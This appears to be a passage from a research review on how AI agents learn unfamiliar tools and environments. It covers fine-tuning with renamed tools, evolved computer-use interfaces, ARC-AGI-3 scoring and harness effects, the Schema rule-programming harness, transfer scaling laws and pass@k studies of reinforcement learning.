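If models memorise tool names because the names never change in training, one remedy is to change them. Lv and colleagues did this as part of a method called perturbation-augmented fine-tuning. They altered 30% of the supervised training data by renaming tools and rewording their descriptions, inserting errors followed by the right correction, and inserting fatal errors followed by a refusal. In the trap test for adult tickets, the model trained on unaltered data lost 50.4% of its normal accuracy, while the model trained on altered data lost 4.1%. Refusals after a fatal error rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. The summary also reports gains in two other tests, but those figures do not match the detailed results.

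This finding suggests that much of the difference between the two models in the earlier comparison comes from the examples they were trained on, and less from imitation itself. The supervised model was trained only on runs in which every call worked, whereas the reinforcement-trained model's training included its own errors.

Training on each type of disturbance mainly fixed the failure it resembled. Training on fatal errors alone raised refusals to 99.2% but left a 38.9% loss in the trap test. Training on recoverable errors alone left refusals at 1.7%. The models seem to have learned several separate habits rather than a general readiness to believe descriptions and error messages. When Fang and colleagues adapted the method to AppWorld with a model of 4 billion weights, it completed 51.6% of the tasks with unseen tools, compared with 56.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The method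 was a rival to their own, so the result is not conclusive, but the gains clearly don't carry over automatically.

In *AdaReasoner*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2026) randomised tool definitions more thoroughly. They trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that accepts images, to solve visual problems with tools that locate objects, crop pictures or draw paths. They replaced the names of tools and inputs with random strings, so that GetWeather might become Func_X7a2, and had another model rewrite the descriptions without changing their meaning. Because the names no longer carried any information, Qwen had to rely on the descriptions.

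Training had two stages, demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning. The demonstrations covered only jigsaw puzzles, and the final test used new definitions for every tool. On a spatial planning benchmark, the model scored 28.0% after training with fixed definitions, no better than before training. It scored 47.3% when Song and colleagues randomised the definitions in the demonstrations only, and 78.9% when they did so in both stages. This is a large effect for a simple change. However, the reinforcement learning stage included the planning task, so the task was not wholly new to the model. The tools also did the same jobs under their new definitions, so the result shows transfer to new descriptions of familiar functions.

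In a separate experiment, Song and colleagues gave a trained model access to A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path around obstacles, which had not appeared in its training. About 94% of the model's calls to A* ran successfully, and its score on navigation tasks rose from 44.8% to 62.3%. But the model also called A* on tasks that only required it to check a given path, where the tool didn't help, and its score on those fell from 94.2% to 80.0%. After reinforcement learning with A* available, the model scored 96.3% on navigation and 99.2% on checking. The model could learn how to call the tool from its description, but it needed practice to learn when not to use it.

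Fang and colleagues looked for the problem in the model's internal representations. After ordinary reinforcement learning on AppWorld, the model represented calls to the same application similarly even when they did different things, and it represented searches in different applications differently. Experience searching Amazon's products therefore did little to help it find Spotify's search tool.

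Their method, ToolCompass, groups calls by function during training. It turns the model's internal representation of each call into a vector z of length 1, and keeps a running average direction μₖ for each function k, such as searching. The probability that a call belongs to function k is

p(k | z) = exp(μₖ·z / τ) / Σⱼ exp(μⱼ·z / τ),

where μₖ·z is larger the more closely the two directions agree, and τ controls how sharply the probability favours the closest match. Training raises the probability of the correct function, while a second term pushes different functions apart. Researchers have to label the functions of the training tools, but the model needs no labels for new tools and runs no extra software after training.

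On AppWorld tasks with unseen tools, ToolCompass raised success from 56.8% to 64.8% for a model with 4 billion weights and from 61.2% to 70.0% for one with 9 billion. The larger model beat GPT-5.5, which scored 63.1%, but the larger model had been trained on AppWorld's other applications. The unseen tools could share functions with the training tools, so the main result concerns recognising a known function in a new application.

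The records of tool calls help explain the gain. An agent using an unfamiliar tool often has to try a call, read the error and try again. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, ToolCompass cut unproductive trials from 12.8 to 4.1 per task and raised useful ones from 10.5 to 12.6. Another method, MatchTIR, rewards calls that match a known correct sequence. It cut useful trials to 4.2, and the smaller model completed only 54.0% of the tasks with unseen tools, fewer than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Training an agent to make fewer mistakes can therefore make it worse at learning a new tool.

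### Graphical applications

Many applications offer no list of callable tools, so a computer-use agent operates them as a person does, by looking at screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. OSWorld 2.0 is a benchmark of 108 computer-use tasks. Its headline measure, full completion, counts a task only if the agent meets every requirement. An agent that did nine of a task's ten parts would score 0 under full completion but 0.9 under a simple partial-credit score. Partial-credit scores for the same runs are never lower and often much higher, so the two should not be compared directly.

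Agashe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Agent Interfaces*, cite full-completion rates on OSWorld 2.0 of 20.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 13.0% for GPT-5.5, neither of which is its developer's newest model. They also tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, which fully completed about 5.6% of the tasks with an ordinary fixed interface and 21.3% with interfaces built by their own system, Agent S4.

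Agashe and colleagues argue that agents often struggle because their interface is poorly suited to the task. An agent may fill in a spreadsheet cell by cell when one line of code would do. It may open a terminal window with the mouse, type a command letter by letter, and try to read the result from a partly covered screenshot. Agent S4 tries to fix this by writing better interfaces, without changing the model's weights or the harness.

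The search starts from a seed repository, a collection of programs for operating the computer, with notes on when to use them. An agent uses the repository to attempt synthetic tasks. A second copy of the same model, the meta-agent, reads the records of those attempts without being told which succeeded, and looks for steps that were slow or failed repeatedly. It then revises the repository or combines two earlier versions. For example, if the agent keeps editing cells one at a time, the meta-agent might write a function that edits a whole range and returns the changed values. The system scores each new version on 15 tasks that the meta-agent never sees, and favours the better versions as starting points for the next round. Each search produced 30 new versions.

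The Qwen agent's score of 21.3% on OSWorld 2.0 is ahead of Claude Opus 4.8's by less than one task out of 108, and that score includes the 15 tasks that the system used to choose between versions, so the two are best regarded as level. But the Qwen agent cost about 1.5% as much to run.

On ScienceBoard, a benchmark of 169 tasks in specialised scientific software, Qwen3.8-27B completed 41.4% of the tasks as an ordinary computer-use agent, 55.0% with the seed repository, and 58.6% with the evolved one. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from the seed repository, before Agent S4 had changed anything. The evolved repository added about six tasks, and the total again includes the 15 tasks used for selection. Giving the agent programs to work with clearly helped a great deal, but the evidence that an agent can improve those programs by itself is weaker.

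In the accounting test, by contrast, the models already had suitable tools, and a purpose-built harness hardly helped. A better interface helps most where the old one was the obstacle. This was clearly the case on OSWorld 2.0, where the same model completed almost four times as many tasks with the evolved interface as with the old one, though it still left nearly four-fifths of the tasks unfinished.

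## Discovering how an undocumented environment works

If a ledger program has no usable manual, a model has to try its controls and work out the rules from what happens. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds AI benchmarks and runs prize competitions, released a test of this ability in March 2026. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 small video games with no stated rules or objective. The official prompt states only that the model is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit moves.

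### Four skills in one game

Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo button, and a click on a chosen cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The first level is easy, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, and tried to make each game unlike existing ones. Players can therefore rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

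ARC Prize divides this ability into exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. In a game called LS20, the player carries a symbol across a grid with limited energy. Exploration means pressing keys and touching objects to find out what they do. Modelling means turning those observations into rules that predict what happens next, for example that touching a certain marker rotates the symbol, or that a yellow station restores energy only once. Goal-setting means working out, without being told, that the symbol has to match a target at the exit. Planning means finding a route that gives the symbol the right shape and colour and reaches the exit before the energy runs out.

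ARC Prize tested candidate games on 486 members of the public, ten for each game, and kept only those that at least two people had finished on their first encounter. Its claim that humans can solve every game means that some people solved each one, but in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders estimate from the official logs that the average tester scored 48%.

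### How wasted actions lower the score

The score is called relative human action efficiency (RHAE). It compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline, which is the median number among the people who completed the level. For level l, let hₗ be the baseline and aₗ the agent's count. The level score is

Sₗ = min(1.15, hₗ / aₗ)²,

and a level that the agent doesn't complete scores 0. A game with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k, scores

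E = min( (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + … + n) ).

The first term caps the score at the weighted share of levels completed. The second term is an average that gives later levels more weight. The benchmark score is the mean of E over all games.

Suppose the baseline for the third level of a five-level game is 20 actions. An agent that takes 20 actions scores 1. An agent that wastes another 20 on keys it already understands takes 40 in total and scores (20/40)² = 0.25. The third level has a weight of 3/15, so the wasted actions reduce its contribution to the game's score from 0.20 to 0.05. An agent that takes 100 actions scores 0.04. Official runs stop at that point, which is five times the baseline.

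RHAE counts only actions taken inside the game. A model can reason for hours, or run a thousand simulations on the side, without lowering its score. RHAE therefore measures how much experience of the game a model needs, which is close to sample efficiency, rather than how much computation it uses.

Very different agents can get the same score. An agent that takes twice the human number of actions to finish all five levels scores 25%, while one that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. Fast levels can also make up for slow ones, because a level score can exceed 100%. The text of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper limits a level score to 115%, but the paper's formula applies that limit before squaring, which would allow 132%. The difference affects only levels that the agent finishes faster than the baseline.

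### From 0.5% to 62.7%

The table gives official scores on 55 "semi-private" games. ARC Prize does not publish these games, but it has to send them to developers' servers when it tests a model. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compiled the May and July scores from ARC Prize's reports. The September score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Month in 2026 | Model | RHAE |
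|---|---|---|
| March (benchmark released) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The scores rose steeply partly because the formula squares the ratio of human actions to agent actions. An agent that goes from using four times as many actions as a human to one and a half times as many raises its score from 6% to 44%. But the increase from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is far too large for squaring alone to explain.

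The harness may also have changed. According to the official prompt in April, a model's entire reply would carry over to the next turn. OpenAI said in July that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. In September, ARC Prize described a "Standard harness" that lets a model keep notes of its choice for the whole game. It is unclear from these descriptions whether ARC Prize changed the software or only described it differently. If the harness now keeps notes that it used to drop, some of the rise to 62.7% comes from that change.

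Practice on similar games is another possible cause. The training data of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra extends past the benchmark's release in March, while the data of the lower-scoring models in the table ends before it. These dates alone don't show that either model practised on such games. ARC Prize suspects that developers' training covered the two earlier ARC benchmarks, on purpose or by accident. It cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colours, though the prompt hadn't mentioned it. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize made the private games harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately unlike them. This makes practice on the public games less useful, but models could still benefit from training on thousands of invented games of the same general kind.

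### How the early models failed

In May 2026, when scores were still below 1%, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. AI coding tools compared each model's reasoning with a correct strategy for the game, and people checked the findings.

Most often, a model noticed the effect of an action but did not turn that observation into a rule it could use. In the game CD82, Opus had seen by its sixth move that one key turned a bucket and another applied paint. It never worked out that it had to copy a target picture by turning the bucket the right way and then painting.

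Models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training. GPT-5.5 treated LS20 as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and wasted actions on controls that LS20 doesn't have. Pretrained knowledge was a handicap here, because a superficial resemblance led the model to assume a whole set of wrong rules.

A model could complete a level without understanding the game. Opus finished the first level of KA59 in 37 actions while acting on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching outlines, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

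Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and pursue it, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right theory without committing to it. In AR25, a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 recognised the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a separate test mode that asked for fuller explanations, so it may not match the reasoning behind the model's official score.

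### Exploring when the rules are known

The replays do not show which of the four skills was weakest, because a player who explores badly also ends up with bad rules. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, April 2026) tested exploration separately. The agent moves around a grid it has only partly seen. Some cells hold tasks with meaningless labels such as YK2A, and the agent can complete a task only after its prerequisites. The prompt explains how the environment works, but the agent has to discover where the tasks are and which tasks depend on which.

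The researchers wanted to count mistakes without assuming one correct strategy. They treat two kinds of place as useful destinations: unvisited cells, and known tasks that are ready to complete. A move that brings the agent no closer to any of them is an error. This is not enough when there are several destinations, since an agent could walk back and forth forever and always be getting closer to one. So the researchers also compute a staleness score for the moves since the agent last made progress,

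Sₜ = cₜ + eₜ + nₜ.

Here cₜ is the number of closed loops in the path, equal to the number of distinct links between cells minus the number of distinct cells plus 1. Walking once around a block of four known cells, for example, uses four links and four cells, so cₜ = 4 − 4 + 1 = 1. The other two terms count each use of a link, and each visit to a cell, beyond the second. When several destinations are open, a move that raises Sₜ is an error. It is an exploration error if the agent needed to find something new, an exploitation error if it needed to act on what it knew, and both if either would have been reasonable.

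Across 13 models, success fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the exploration error (R² = 0.947) and had no clear relation to the exploitation error (R² = 0.006). Some of this follows from the design, because an agent that never finds the goal cannot reach it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time. Unlike the greedy bandit players described earlier, which left many buttons untried, these stronger models could search unknown territory well when they knew the rules. Yet they scored only 0.50% and 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that their main difficulty there was finding out the rules and the goal, or remembering what they had found.

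Weaker models improved with a little help. A one-sentence instruction to prioritise exploration raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 63% to 80%. Park and colleagues also gave models a running list of visited cells, unvisited neighbours and known tasks, which the models could have worked out from their own history. This list raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 63.0% to 92.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 51.9% to 88.9%.

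Meaningful labels had mixed effects. When the tasks were labeled as steps in cooking pasta, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%, presumably because it could guess what to look for. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed at 25% and explored worse than before.

### What the harness let models remember

OpenAI found a memory problem in the official ARC-AGI-3 harness as well. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each reply, and in OpenAI's own products that reasoning stays in the conversation. The official harness discarded it after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its recent moves and the brief notes it had attached to them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. As the conversation grew, the model also lost access to its oldest moves.

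OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its private reasoning and used compaction, which replaces old material with a summary when the conversation gets too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing its model at its best, but the explanation is plausible and fits the replays. A model that has to reinterpret a game on every turn will probably keep changing its theory, as GPT-5.5 did in AR25.

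ARC Prize has since adopted a second official harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses the memory features a developer designed for its model. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses on the semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
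| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two harnesses' best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. Changing the harness raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum effort, and by 80 points at low effort. With its memory intact, Astra did almost equally well however much it reasoned.

In the Standard column, Astra oddly did better with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize does not explain why. One possible reason is that a model with no private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model on low effort thinks in private and that reasoning is lost.

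Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even when they solved a game. It now finds that frontier models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as a person. In replays, Astra keeps compact notes in its own notation, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for changing the lengths of two coloured parts.

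ARC Prize still treats the Standard score as the fair comparison between developers, and argues that a generally intelligent system should manage with notes alone. That is reasonable to ask of a future system. But the Standard score is a poor guide to how well a model learns in ordinary use, because the model loses its reasoning after every move in the test, while the developer's software usually preserves it.

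### Writing the rules as a program

Preserved reasoning is still prose, which can be vague or inconsistent without anyone noticing. Zeng and colleagues built a harness, Schema, in which the model writes its understanding of a game as a runnable program. Schema includes tools for testing and using the program, and the model decides when to call them.

The model first writes a program P that predicts the result of an action:

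(ôₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁) = P(zₜ, oₜ, aₜ).

Here oₜ is the current screen, aₜ is the action and ôₜ₊₁ is the predicted next screen. The internal state zₜ holds any information the program needs from earlier steps, such as which piece the player has selected.

The harness then runs every recorded action through the program P and lists the wrong predictions. P passes only if the list is empty. In the third level of LS20, the first version matched 138 of 139 recorded actions. It predicted that the carried symbol would stay orange, but the symbol turned blue. The model added a rule for the marker that changes colours, and the new version matched all 139.

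A program that predicts correctly can also be used in place of the game to plan moves. The model specifies a target, and a search algorithm looks for a series of moves that reaches it inside the program. On the same level, a breadth-first search, which tries all one-move plans, then all two-move plans, and so on, found a 15-move solution after going through 795 distinct states, and none of the simulated moves counted as actions.

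Finally, the harness carries out the plan one action at a time and compares each new screen with the prediction. If they differ, it cancels the rest of the plan and returns control to the model, which has a new case to explain.

Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with two coding harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which already let a model keep notes and run programs. On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code and 99.2% in Schema. With Schema it won all 25 games, up from 14, and took 57% as many actions in total as the human baseline. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 45.4% to 86.1%, and GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort rose from 62.3% to 96.7%. With Schema, Opus 4.8 also got full marks on AR25, CD82, KA59 and LS20, four games in which ARC Prize had described failures by Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

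The researchers removed parts of Schema one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They ran these tests with Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that took people the most actions.

| Version | RHAE | What happened in one level without the part |
|---|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% | – |
| Rules written as prose | 58.8% | 1,219 actions to assemble a set of shapes, against 279 |
| No check against history | 62.3% | A revised rule broke 15 of 16 earlier predictions |
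| No search | 59.2% | 233 actions, against 65 |
| No stop at a wrong prediction | 52.4% | 42 more actions after the plan had failed |

The "no search" row comes from the fifth level of LS20, which shows the effect of planning separately from modelling. When the agent entered that level, its program had passed all 252 checks, so its rules fitted everything the agent had seen so far. The agent still took more than three times as many actions as the full system because it worked out its routes by hand, without search.

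The last row has the largest loss. In the second level of LS20, an agent planned 43 moves on the assumption that it could refuel twice at the same station. The station visibly disappeared on the first move, but the agent carried on with the plan, returned to the empty spot and ran out of energy. Without the automatic stop, 58% of all actions in the ten games came after a prediction in the same plan had already failed.

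These differences are less certain than they look in the table. In the main experiment, the same model with the full version of Schema averaged 84.8% on the same ten games, 12 points more than in this comparison. The comparison limited each game to 2,000 actions, but that doesn't explain the gap, because Opus 4.8 had completed its last level in each game in fewer than 1,000. The gap is larger than the loss from removing the check against history, so if chance variation between runs caused the gap, it could also have caused that loss. There is good evidence that a structured harness helps, but not enough to rank its parts.

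### Tests on other games

Schema's designers could study the public ARC-AGI-3 games while building it, so results on other games matter. In August 2026, Battleday and colleagues released DiG-bench, a set of 70 text games in which the player has to discover the rules and how to win. Lives are limited, so a careless guess can end the game. For every game, at least one person solved it on the first attempt. The best model in the benchmark's own tests, Claude Opus 5, won 71.4% of the games overall and 40% of those in the two hardest of its seven tiers.

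In one game, the player types strings of the letters a to d and learns whether each satisfies a hidden rule. The player then has to classify eight new strings and loses a life for each mistake. GPT-6 Astra, running in Schema, saw that "a" passed and guessed that strings had to end in a. When "ba" failed, it guessed that they had to start and end in a. When "ac" passed, it replaced that guess with "more a's than b's". It then tested "baa", "abba" and "cad", and the results matched the new rule. After twelve practice strings, it classified all eight quiz strings correctly.

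Zeng and colleagues ran Astra three times on the 21 public DiG-bench games. At medium effort, it won an average of 8.7 games in the basic harness and 19.3 in Schema. At maximum effort, it averaged 18.0 and 20.3. Their headline result, a win in all 21 games, comes from a single run. Raising the effort to maximum closed most of the gap between the two harnesses, except in the hardest tier. Over all three effort levels, Astra won 17 of 27 attempts in that tier with Schema and 5 with the basic harness.

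MazeBench tests whether discoveries last through a long game. Its three-dimensional world has 256 connected rooms and 100 gems. In a single 36-hour run, Astra with Schema collected 33 gems and visited 139 rooms. The 50 best human players on the leaderboard had medians of 29 gems and 137 rooms, although the best of them collected 80 gems. After 20,673 actions, Astra had 30 gems with Schema, compared with 23 in Codex. About 2,600 actions into the run, it learned that a player on ice slides until something blocks the way or the ice ends. Almost 25,000 actions later, after the harness had compacted the conversation at least 35 more times, it entered a new ice maze, added the room's layout to its program and found a 38-move route to the gem. Its code for sliding had not changed, and every move went as predicted.

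### Whose ability was it?

GPT-5.6 Sol provides the clearest comparison, because it played the same 25 public games in four harnesses, though different teams ran the tests.

| Harness | What the model has to work with | RHAE |
|---|---|---|
| Official basic harness | Its brief notes and a limited record of moves | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | Its own earlier reasoning and summaries of older material | 38.3% |
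| Codex | Files for notes, and the means to run code | 62.3% |
| Schema | A program of the rules, with checks, search and automatic stops | 96.7% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that frontier models can already understand unfamiliar environments and need the right harness to use that ability. The model's weights were the same in all four rows, and no harness contained the rules of any game. The model chose what to try, worked out the rules and wrote the program. Codex and Claude Code already let it test its rules and search for plans, so much of Schema's advantage over them comes from making the model do both consistently.

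On the other reading, Schema provides part of the skill. Ordinary software that people designed searches systematically, replays every past action and stops at the first unexpected result, which are all things a skilled experimenter does. A person who kept walking towards a refuelling station after seeing it vanish would not get credit for understanding the game just because a supervisor could have stopped them. The comparison with human players is also uneven, because ARC Prize's testers had no computer to simulate thousands of moves.

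Each reading is right about different steps in the table. The move from 13.3% to 38.3%, like Astra's rise in the Provider Adapter, comes from returning to the model what it had already thought and seen, which is good evidence that the harness was blocking an existing ability. The steps up to 96.7% add tools and discipline, so they measure the combined system. The combined score is the relevant one for judging what an agent can do tomorrow, since anyone can install the harness. It is less informative about whether the model would organise its own learning in a situation without a ready-made harness.

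The division is also shifting as models improve. When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets it run code, Astra built much of this apparatus itself. In a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the guards' patrols, and check its predictions against the screen. Astra also scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, which shows that it doesn't need Schema for these games. A change of software can produce such jumps, but what they imply for takeoff depends on whether real work has similar obstacles.

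*ExplorationBench* (2026) could distinguish more precisely between an agent's ability to discover rules and its ability to use them. Agents receive a flawed manual for an invented world and test it by running programs or proofs. Some agents choose their own tests, others get the results of a fixed series of tests, and others get the complete rules. If an agent does well with the complete rules but badly after choosing its own tests, it has trouble discovering the rules.

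### Public games and costly mistakes

Schema's ARC-AGI-3 score should not be compared with the official ones. ARC Prize made the public games easier than the private ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games but 7.8% on the semi-private set in the same kind of harness. ARC Prize does not report public scores on its official leaderboard, partly because a harness can contain human knowledge of the games. To demonstrate this, it released a harness that scores 100% by replaying human moves.

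Schema does nothing of that kind, but subtler tuning is possible. Before the release, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the rest. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of TR87 but left it at 0.0% on BP35. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper treats this as evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to new games. Since neither game was among the three, it is better evidence that they carry over unevenly. BP35 is still difficult for some models using Schema. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 60.9% on it, though Fable 5 scored 93.5%. The results on DiG-bench and MazeBench make it unlikely that Schema works only on ARC-AGI-3, but it has not been tested on the private games of ARC-AGI-3 or DiG-bench.

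The larger doubt is whether these results would hold in environments that lack what all these games have in common. In the games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one observation can refute a rule. The screen or the text shows when a level is complete. A player who fails loses a few actions or a life and can start again. Schema relies on results being consistent when it requires a program to match every past action and stops at the first mismatch. In a noisy setting, a correct program would repeatedly fail that check.

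In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) tested five models in a simulated laboratory campaign, where an agent has a fixed number of noisy measurements to find the best candidate. Because a high reading may be luck, the agent has to divide its measurements between new candidates and repeat tests of promising ones. Three of the models spent most of their measurements on repeats. On synthetic data, another trusted single readings too readily, and all five made a worse final choice than a simple scripted strategy. As in the grid experiment of Park and colleagues, a list partly fixed the problem. When the agents could see which candidates they had not tried, they repeated fewer measurements, and on real protein data two of them chose much better. These were minimal agents without tools, so a better harness might help here too.

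A test copy of a ledger program is much like these games: the agent can post an entry, check the balance, delete the entry and try again, and the program will behave the same way each time. An agent that could write its own model of LS20 could probably learn by trial that "recognise" books the whole insurance cost at once. But it would learn only the rules that the program enforces, and these might not include the company's policies, as in the Odoo study.

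## How much further training turns knowledge into skill

An agent that works out how to use a ledger program by trial and error needs time and many actions to do it, and has to repeat the work next month if it retains nothing. Developers can instead train it beforehand with demonstrations or rewards. How much training it needs depends on how much of the skill it already has from pretraining.

### What pretraining is worth in data

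Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this for programming. They trained models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some models started from random weights, and others had first learned to predict English text. The researchers then estimated how much extra Python a model starting from random weights would have needed to predict Python as well as the pretrained one. They called this amount the effective data transferred, T, and found that

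T = k · F^α · N^β,

where F is the number of characters of Python in the fine-tuning data and N is the number of weights. For models pretrained on English, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, about as much text as a short novel, the formula gives a T of about 140 million characters. Learning English was therefore worth about 475 times as much Python as the model received. The measured curve puts the figure closer to 1,000, so the formula is only a rough guide to any single case. T grows by a factor of 10^0.18, or about 1.5, with ten times more Python, and by 10^0.38, or about 2.4, with ten times more weights.

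When half of the pretraining data was code in other languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. The same small model then starts with the equivalent of about 550 million characters of Python, but ten times more Python raises T by only a quarter. Hernandez and colleagues interpret a small α as a sign that the two kinds of data are closely related. A small gain from extra data can therefore mean that the model has already learned most of what it could from that data.

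The formula holds only when fine-tuning data is scarce. With plenty of Python data, small models pretrained on English did worse than small models trained only on Python, an effect the researchers call ossification. They also measured only how well models predict code, and a model can predict code well but still write programs that fail.

Later work has changed the form of the law. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) models the prediction error directly, as

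L = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E,

where p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the error that no training can remove. More pretraining shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves G, the transfer gap. If G is large, only data from the task itself will help. For image models, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that more pretraining data usually helps more than a larger model or more fine-tuning data. None of these laws covers an agent that learns from rewards.

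### Pass@k, and the case that rewards only make skills reliable

Researchers who study reinforcement learning usually start from a different measurement, which is how often the model already succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99.4%. Someone who tried it once would probably conclude that it couldn't solve the problem. In practice the success rate is unknown, so researchers sample n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. They then average the estimates over all problems.

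*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B before and after 450 steps of training on mathematics problems, with a reward for each correct answer.

| Problems | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@256 before | Pass@256 after |
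|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, used in training | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| Omni-MATH, held out | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| MATH500 | 34.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

Training greatly improved the model's first attempts, but with 256 attempts the untrained model solved slightly more problems. The same pattern appeared in programming and visual reasoning, and in models of up to 32 billion weights. On a set of 30 competition problems, the untrained model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved. Lucky guesses don't explain this, because when the researchers read the untrained model's solutions to 25 school problems it rarely got right, they found at least one valid derivation for 24 of them.

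Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model produce its good solutions more often, but with somewhat less variety. By contrast, training on a stronger model's written reasoning raised pass@k at every k they tested.

Later checks mostly support a small loss, but not in every model. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) tests the comparison more strictly on 1,060 new competition problems. Two reinforcement-trained models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their starting models at between about 11 and 63 attempts, while two larger models showed no clear loss. The losses appeared only when models could write up to 32,000 tokens, because tighter limits cut off more of the starting models' long answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3% after training Qwen3-14B and calls the result decisive. But solving 20 of 30 problems before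 training and 19 after would give the same figures, so the drop may be a single problem.

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) shows how a model's existing strategies can limit what further training achieves. The researchers gave a small model arithmetic problems in an invented notation. In some, the model had to find the result of a series of operations, which is easiest working forwards. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which is easiest working backwards. The researchers first taught one copy of the model only to work forwards, another only to work backwards, and a third to do either at random. All three began with about 80% accuracy on short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer ones, the forward copy levelled off at about 60% and the backward copy at about 50%, and neither developed the method it lacked. The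 third copy reached at least 95% because it had learned which method suited which problem.

### The case that rewards can build skills

In other experiments, models learned to combine skills they had only used separately. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model functions that change strings of letters. Suppose f reverses a string and g doubles its last letter. A model that knows both functions may still fail to work out that applying f and then g to "abc" gives "cbaa". After reinforcement learning on some combinations, the model could solve others it had not seen, including longer ones. It could also combine skills in a different task if it already knew that task's separate skills. Training the model to predict the same data as text had none of these effects.

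To teach a model to combine skills, training has to include tasks that combine them. Yuan and colleagues found that rewarding a model for single functions improved its performance only on single functions. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result for mathematics, where models that had mastered two skills through reinforcement learning usually failed on problems that needed both. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights scored 69.4% on chains of three problems after training on linked pairs, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, whereas practice on separate skills may not prepare a model to combine them. For bookkeeping, this suggests training on whole month-ends as well as single entries.

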